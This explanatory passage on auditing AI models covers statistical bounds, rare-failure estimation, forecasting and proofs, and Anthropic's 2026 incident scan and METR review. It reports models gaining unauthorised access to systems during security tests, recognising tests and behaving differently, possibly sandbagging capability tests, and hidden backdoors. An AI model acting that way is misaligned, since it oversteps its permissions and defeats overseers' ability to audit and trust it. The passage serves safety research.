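The results also depend on how researchers plant the behaviour. *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) compared models that showed the same quirk equally strongly but had learned it in different ways, and found that tools for reading the internals worked much better on some than on others. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) warns that a tool's advantage on planted behaviours may not carry over to behaviours that arise naturally. The same caution applies to backdoor scanners and to the benchmark of planted flaws in image classifiers.

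### Is an audit worth doing?

Even an accurate audit helps only if somebody acts differently because of it. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, doubted in 2022 that audits of powerful AI systems would change what people do. If an audit finds that a model is safe, he argued, the developer could have released it without the audit. If it finds that the model would kill everyone, the developer doesn't release it, but a less careful developer then uses the same approach and builds a model that does kill everyone. An audit could still gain time by convincing everyone of the danger, but only if people were uncertain about the risk beforehand, the evidence persuaded most of them, and the extra time made a difference. Shah preferred to use interpretability during training, where it might prevent the problem.

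One reply was that the tools could become standard at every major developer. A developer with a lead would then have time to fix a model that failed. If a certain way of training kept producing unsafe models, others might take the warning seriously. Shah hadn't ruled out audits, and in March 2023 he added that his comment had undersold them. If others know that a developer audits its models deeply, they have less reason to fear a reckless release and may be less inclined to race. He had no strong view on the size of this effect.

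Charlie Steiner, another participant in the discussion, argued that an audit helps directly only if the developer can understand and fix what it finds, because training a new model with the same method is likely to produce the same fault. He saw audits mainly as quality control for developers who already have good reason to trust their methods. Another commenter worried that developers would ignore any warning less serious than a clear plan to kill many people, or would train the model until the audit tool stopped flagging problems.

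That last worry is also a reason to keep some tools out of training. Neel Nanda pointed out that a model gets no feedback on how its internals look to an auditor, so it is under no pressure to disguise them. Training against the auditor's tool creates that pressure. For the same reason, a search for adversarial examples is a weaker audit once the developer has used it in training.

Shah's objection is much weaker for backdoors in models that people download. A company that finds a trigger can reject the model or try to repair it, and it benefits even if nobody else does the same. For powerful systems, a working adversarial example could also make the persuasion he describes more likely to succeed. Other developers may dispute what a feature in another developer's network means, but they can run the input on their own models and check whether they fail the same way.

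## What does a failed search for adversarial examples tell an auditor?

A failed search may mean that the model has no adversarial examples of the kind the auditor looked for, or only that the search was too weak to find them. The auditor of a chatbot can't settle this by trying every possible prompt, because there are far too many. In *Impact stories for model internals*, Nitishinskaya pointed out that a developer who finds an adversarial example benefits even if the method was "somewhat hacky", because anyone can run the model on the input and watch it fail. But to be sure that there are none, the developer would have to search extremely thoroughly, or use a method rigorous enough to put a useful bound on how likely the model is to be dangerous.

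### What random testing can rule out

Statistics provides a bound if the auditor draws test prompts at random from the ones the model will meet in use. Let $p$ be the chance that the model fails on such a prompt. The chance of seeing no failures in $n$ independent trials is $(1-p)^n$, and the 95% upper bound is the value of $p$ that makes this 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

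If a model failed more than about once in 1,000 uses, an auditor who ran 3,000 trials would see at least one failure more than 95% of the time. Seeing none therefore puts an upper bound of about 1 in 1,000 on the failure rate. But at that rate, the model would fail about 1,000 times in a million uses. Lowering the bound to 1 in a million takes 3 million trials without a failure, and a model with that failure rate and a million uses a day would still fail about once a day.

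Chatbots add another difficulty because they usually choose their words partly at random, so they may answer the same prompt safely many times before failing. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) tested five chatbots on 313 harmful requests without jailbreaks. Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to 1.6% of the requests when it always chose the most likely next token. Over 10,000 sampled answers per request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74.0% of the requests.

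Another model judged the answers, and its mistakes could explain some of this increase. A judge that wrongly flagged one answer in 10,000 would flag at least one answer to 63% of the requests. But the same judge flagged answers from Olmo-3-7B to only 17.9% of the requests, so its mistakes probably don't explain most of the increase for Llama.

### Why the bound doesn't carry over to an adversarial search

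If an auditor runs GCG 3,000 times and it never succeeds, the auditor can't conclude that the model fails on fewer than 1 in 1,000 prompts, because that bound requires independent samples from real use. GCG produces strings that people would hardly ever type, and its runs all miss the same kinds of failure. If a failure depends on a phrase that the gradient doesn't point toward, more runs will miss it for the same reason the first one did. Gradient masking, in which a network's own gradients don't lead to its adversarial examples, also makes repeated runs miss failures.

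The true failure rate in ordinary use could be far above or far below 1 in 1,000. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, note that an optimiser can find failures too rare to come up in practice. The optimiser can also miss common failures if it searches over the wrong kind of input or gets stuck before reaching the worst case.

An auditor can learn from a failed search only if they know how often the search finds failures that exist. For example, Bullwinkel and colleagues' backdoor scanner missed 12% of the models with one standard test backdoor and raised no false alarms. If 10% of models had this kind of backdoor, a scan that found nothing would lower the probability that a model has it from 10% to 1.3%. A scanner that found only half of the backdoors would lower it to 5.3%. These figures apply only to failures like the ones in the test.

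### Estimating failures too rare to sample

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, studied how to estimate the probability of a failure that random sampling would almost never produce. They used small transformers with one, two or four layers. The "failure" was the model giving a particular next token the highest probability, on inputs made of random tokens of a certain type, such as Spanish words or pieces of Python code. They ran each model on about 4.3 billion ($2^{32}$) inputs to find the true probabilities, and picked tokens with probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion. Each estimation method could then use only 65,536 ($2^{16}$) model runs.

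Two of their methods search for inputs that cause the failure. They use importance sampling, which draws inputs from a distribution $q$ that makes the failure more common than it is under the ordinary distribution $p$, and then corrects for the difference:

$$\Pr_{x\sim p}[\text{failure}] = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim q}\left[\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\,\mathbf{1}[\text{failure on } x]\right]$$

The last factor is 1 if the model fails on $x$ and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose one input in a million causes a failure under $p$, and the auditor finds a distribution $q$ under which one in ten does. Each failing input is then 100,000 times more likely than before, so each failure counts as 1/100,000. A thousand samples would contain about 100 failures, which add up to 0.001, and dividing by 1,000 gives the correct 1 in a million. An adversarial search can therefore be used to estimate the probability of failure, but only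 if the auditor can calculate how much more likely the search made each input.

One of these methods chooses the token at each position separately, using average gradients. The other adapts GCG into a random walk through whole inputs. Choosing tokens separately worked better on the smaller models, and the random walk worked better on the larger ones, probably because tokens interact in more complicated ways in larger models.

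Wu and Hilton's other two methods use activations and don't search for a failing input. The better one, quadratic logit decomposition (QLD), records the activation vector just before the model computes its logits. It splits each vector into two uncorrelated parts, $a$ and $b$, and combines every $a$ with every $b$. This turns 65,536 real vectors into 4.3 billion artificial ones, and QLD counts how many of those would make the model choose the rare token.

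For example, suppose the failure occurs only when $a$ and $b$ are both unusually high, and each is high on 1 in 1,000 inputs. About 66 of the recorded vectors have a high $a$ and about 66 have a high $b$, but probably none has both. QLD pairs every recorded $a$ with every recorded $b$, and counts about 4,300 failures among the 4.3 billion combinations, or 1 in a million. This estimate is correct if $a$ and $b$ are independent. But $a$ and $b$ can be uncorrelated and still tend to be high on the same inputs, in which case the failure is more common than QLD estimates.

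The input searches gave the most accurate estimates, followed by QLD. The fourth method, which fits a normal distribution to the gap between the rare token's logit and the highest logit, was barely better than guessing the same probability for every token. Wu and Hilton are still interested in activation methods, because importance sampling works only if the search can find failing inputs. Their example is a model that outputs the SHA-256 hash of its input, a scrambled 256-bit code. Nobody can feasibly find an input that produces a given code, but treating the output as random gives a probability of 1 in $2^{256}$ without any search.

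Searches also found nothing in less extreme cases. Parulekar and Liu (2026) report in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* that for the rarest tokens, the input searches often found no failing input and returned an estimate of zero. Wu and Hilton had dealt with zeros by adjusting each method's estimates to fit the true probabilities, which a real auditor wouldn't know. QLD avoided the zeros but tended to overestimate the probabilities.

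Parulekar and Liu's own method breaks a rare event into a series of more common ones. Suppose a tenth of the activations bring the rare token to within some distance of being the top choice. The method generates new activations that bring it at least that close, checks what share of them bring it closer still, and repeats. If the share is 1 in 10 at each of six steps, the estimate is 1 in a million. The new activations come from a distribution fitted to real ones, so a poor fit makes the estimate wrong.

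When overestimates and underestimates counted about equally, this method beat the strongest earlier one on the one-layer and four-layer models and nearly tied with it on the two-layer model. When underestimates counted much more, QLD could do better because it tends to overestimate, so Parulekar and Liu suggest that an auditor concerned about catastrophes may prefer it.

All these estimates depend on the chosen distribution of inputs. Christiano's hypothetical model that misbehaves when its input contains the factors of RSA-2048 would almost never fail on random text, but anyone who had the factors could make it fail every time. Wu and Hilton suggest using a distribution broad enough to give at least a tiny probability to any input the model could receive in use. To avoid false alarms, the auditor would then have to define a catastrophe so strictly that the model couldn't cause one by accident.

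A developer could also train a model to lower the estimate, as long as the estimate is differentiable in the weights. With importance sampling, this is essentially adversarial training, because the training signal comes from failing inputs found by the search. QLD needs no failing inputs, so training against its estimate might reduce failures that nobody knows how to trigger, which is also the aim of LAT. Wu and Hilton make this argument but don't test it. The model could instead learn to make $a$ and $b$ high only on the same rare inputs, which would lower QLD's estimate even if the real probability stayed the same. An auditor would therefore need to check the result with another method.

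Wu and Hilton acknowledge that single tokens are an unrealistic kind of failure because a filter could easily block them. Angell and colleagues applied importance sampling to whole chatbot answers, estimating how often a model would answer a fixed prompt harmfully. To make harmful answers more common, they created an unsafe version of the model by steering its activations using the refusal direction. They sampled answers from this version and weighted each one by how likely the original model was to give it. To keep the two versions similar, they mixed the next-token probabilities of both and switched back to the original model partway through the answer.

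The estimates matched those from ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. About 500 samples were enough to estimate a probability of around 1 in 10,000. Using the model's internals clearly made this measurement faster, although Angell and colleagues note that prompting or further training could also produce an unsafe version of the model. The method doesn't find new prompts, and harmless rewording of a request could change the probability by several orders of magnitude, so an auditor would have to repeat the measurement for many versions of each request.

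### Extrapolating from the worst prompts

Jones and colleagues used near misses to forecast failures that a small test would not reveal. They measured each prompt's elicitation probability, which is the chance that the model's answer to it shows the unwanted behaviour. Most of the risk usually comes from the few prompts with the highest values. If $Q(n)$ is the level that one prompt in $n$ exceeds, they found that for large $n$

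$$-\log Q(n) \approx C\,n^{-k}$$

where $C$ and $k$ are constants that they fitted to the ten highest values in the test.

For example, suppose the worst prompt in 100 gets a dangerous answer with probability $10^{-8}$, and the worst in 1,000 with probability $10^{-4}$. Testing ten times as many prompts halved the exponent. If that pattern continues, the probability will be $10^{-2}$ for the worst prompt in 10,000 and $10^{-1}$ for the worst in 100,000. A test that sampled one answer to each of the first 1,000 prompts would almost certainly have found no dangerous answers.

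The method was tested on prompts written by a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which produced 100,000 for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, all asking how to make it. Between 100 and 1,000 of these prompts were used to forecast how bad the worst of 10,000 to 90,000 prompts would be. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, but the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, so some must have been very far off. A simpler method, which fitted a curve to all the prompts instead of only the worst, had an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude. It also underestimated the true value 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the main method, and underestimates are the more dangerous kind of error because they give developers false confidence.

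Most of these tests measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which takes a single forward pass. In a smaller test on Claude 3.5 Haiku, Jones and colleagues sampled real answers and checked them for a key ingredient or other telling word. In 75% of cases, they correctly forecast whether the worst prompt would succeed more than half the time.

A deployment can be risky even if no single prompt is. The chance of at least one failure in $n$ uses is

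$$1 - \prod_{i=1}^{n}(1 - p_i)$$

where $p_i$ is the elicitation probability of the $i$-th prompt. With a million prompts that each have a one-in-a-million chance of causing a failure, it is 63%.

The forecasts can also help an auditor plan a search. Jones and colleagues used them to decide whether to spend a fixed budget on many prompts from a cheap model or fewer from a more expensive one. Choosing by forecast was right 63% of the time, compared with 54% for always choosing the option that was better more often. When the two options differed by more than a factor of 100, choosing by forecast was right 79% of the time.

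The method assumes that the test prompts come from the same distribution as the prompts the model receives in use, but attackers adapt their prompts to the model. Jones and colleagues extrapolated by at most three orders of magnitude, while popular chatbots answer billions of prompts a day. The trend can only predict failures that have near misses, so if a backdoor responds only to an exact phrase, the ten worst ordinary prompts may show no trace of it.

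### Proving that failures are absent

For a simple enough model, an auditor can rule out adversarial examples without searching. The toy panda classifier from the explanation of PGD computes the score $4x_1 - 6x_2 + 5x_3 - 1$, which was 0.10 for the original image. Changing each pixel by at most $\varepsilon$ changes the score by at most $(4 + 6 + 5)\varepsilon = 15\varepsilon$. If $\varepsilon$ is 0.006, the score can fall by at most 0.09, so it stays above zero. This proves that none of the infinitely many permitted changes will fool the classifier.

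In a deep network, one can work out the range of possible values for each unit in the first layer, use those ranges to find the ranges for the second layer, and so on. But the ranges quickly become too wide. Suppose one unit computes $u = x$ and another computes $v = -x$, where $x$ is between −1 and 1. Their sum is always zero, but a proof that uses only the two ranges has to allow for any sum from −2 to 2. Someone who understands that $v = -u$ can prove that the sum is exactly zero.

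Mechanistic interpretability could make proofs about a network's performance shorter and their bounds tighter. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes how researchers turn an explanation of a network into a program called a verifier, which computes a guaranteed worst-case bound on the network's performance. A more accurate explanation gives a tighter bound or takes less computation to check, so an auditor can use the bound to judge the explanation as well as the network.

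*Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) studies proofs of how accurately transformers find the largest of $K$ numbers. The obvious way to prove this is to run the network on every possible input. With 50 possible numbers and $K = 4$, that would take 6.25 million runs, and each extra number in the list would multiply this by 50. Understanding how the network found the largest number led to proofs that needed less computation.

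These networks had a single layer of attention and no MLP blocks. Even for them, the researchers could do little to shorten the part of the proof about how attention affects the output. The main obstacle was the error left over by the explanation. Because this error has no known structure, a proof has to assume that every piece of it shifts the result in the wrong direction, and the pieces compound. The paper suggests settling for guarantees about typical cases rather than the worst case, which would make the method more like Wu and Hilton's estimates.

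A proven bound on accuracy doesn't rule out every failure either. A proof that a model is right on at least 99% of inputs still allows failures on up to 1 in 100, whereas 3,000 random trials without a failure would rule out a failure rate above 1 in 1,000 with 95% confidence. For chatbots, an auditor would also need a formal definition of failure. Wu and Hilton suggest that one could define it by another model's judgment, such as whether GPT-4 finds a bug in the code. The proof would then have to cover both models, and it would be no more reliable than that judgment.

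### How long a search takes to find something

An auditor can also report how much effort it takes to find a failure, as Redwood did when it measured how long contractors needed to fool its injury classifier. If we assume a team finds failures at a steady rate, then 300 hours of searching without finding one gives a 95% upper bound of one failure per 100 hours, by the same calculation as for random trials. This bound applies only to that team using those methods, but it gives a rough idea of the effort that similar attackers would need.

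A stronger search can succeed where an earlier one failed. With further training, the ring adversary won nearly half its games against a version of KataGo that had previously beaten it every time. The earlier losses were an accurate measure of the adversary's strength at the time, but they were little evidence of how a stronger one would do.

A wider search can have the same effect. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes an audit of past behaviour rather than a search for new inputs. In July 2026, the company reported three incidents in which its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during security tests. It had scanned about 141,000 transcripts of tests in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet, but the AI agent that helped find the transcripts had missed some. In August, while assembling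 material for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, staff found the missing transcripts, which contained a fourth incident.

Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts. A first pass flagged 9.2 million with signs of internet access, such as public IP addresses, and Claude reviewed those. The scan found the four known incidents and no others of similar or worse severity. Finding all four is a useful but weak check on the scan. A scan that detects only half of such incidents would still find all four about 6% of the time, and the staff already knew about these four when they designed the scan.

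### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) relies partly on an absence of findings. It argues that Anthropic's models are unlikely to cause catastrophic harm through misalignment, meaning goals or tendencies that their developer doesn't want. One of its claims is that severe misalignment throughout a model's behaviour is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed. Anthropic bases this claim on its experience with earlier models and with deliberately adversarial training processes, on how it trained the current models, and on an alignment assessment in which it looked for signs of misalignment.

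In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. According to the blogger thezvi in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, METR questioned the report's methodology but affirmed that the risk was low.

The value of a clean result depends on how often the assessment would miss a real problem. Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 10% chance that a model is severely misaligned, and that the assessment would miss the problem 80% of the time. If an aligned model always passes, a clean result lowers the probability of severe misalignment only to 8.2%. If the assessment would miss the problem just 5% of the time, the same result lowers it to 0.6%. These numbers are invented, and nobody knows the real miss rate for a severely misaligned model.

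The miss rate could be high because models can tell when someone is testing them. *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* (Kumari) describes the risk report, in which Anthropic found that its models sometimes recognised tests and changed their behaviour. The company said this might happen more consistently than its researchers believed, and that it could only measure the problem imperfectly. If a model can tell tests from real use, even a very large number of test prompts is not a sample of real use. A model that behaves well only in tests would pass all of them, much as a model with a concealed backdoor passes any test that lacks the trigger.

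This problem could also undermine several of Anthropic's arguments at once, because much of its experience with earlier models comes from similar tests. If four arguments each had a 30% chance of being wrong, the chance that all four were wrong would be 0.8% if they were independent, but could be as high as 30% if they all depended on the same assumption.

Anthropic's claim that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities is open to the same doubt, because a model could deliberately do badly on capability tests. Anthropic lists as limitations of its analysis that these capabilities could be stronger than it believes and that capabilities could change suddenly with scale. If they do change suddenly, a clean result for one model might not carry over to a larger one.

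Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and described their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could veto or redact the review but made no redactions, and METR says it didn't change any conclusions before publication. The reviewers ran no search of their own, so their agreement that the risk is low adds a second opinion on Anthropic's evidence but no new evidence about the models.
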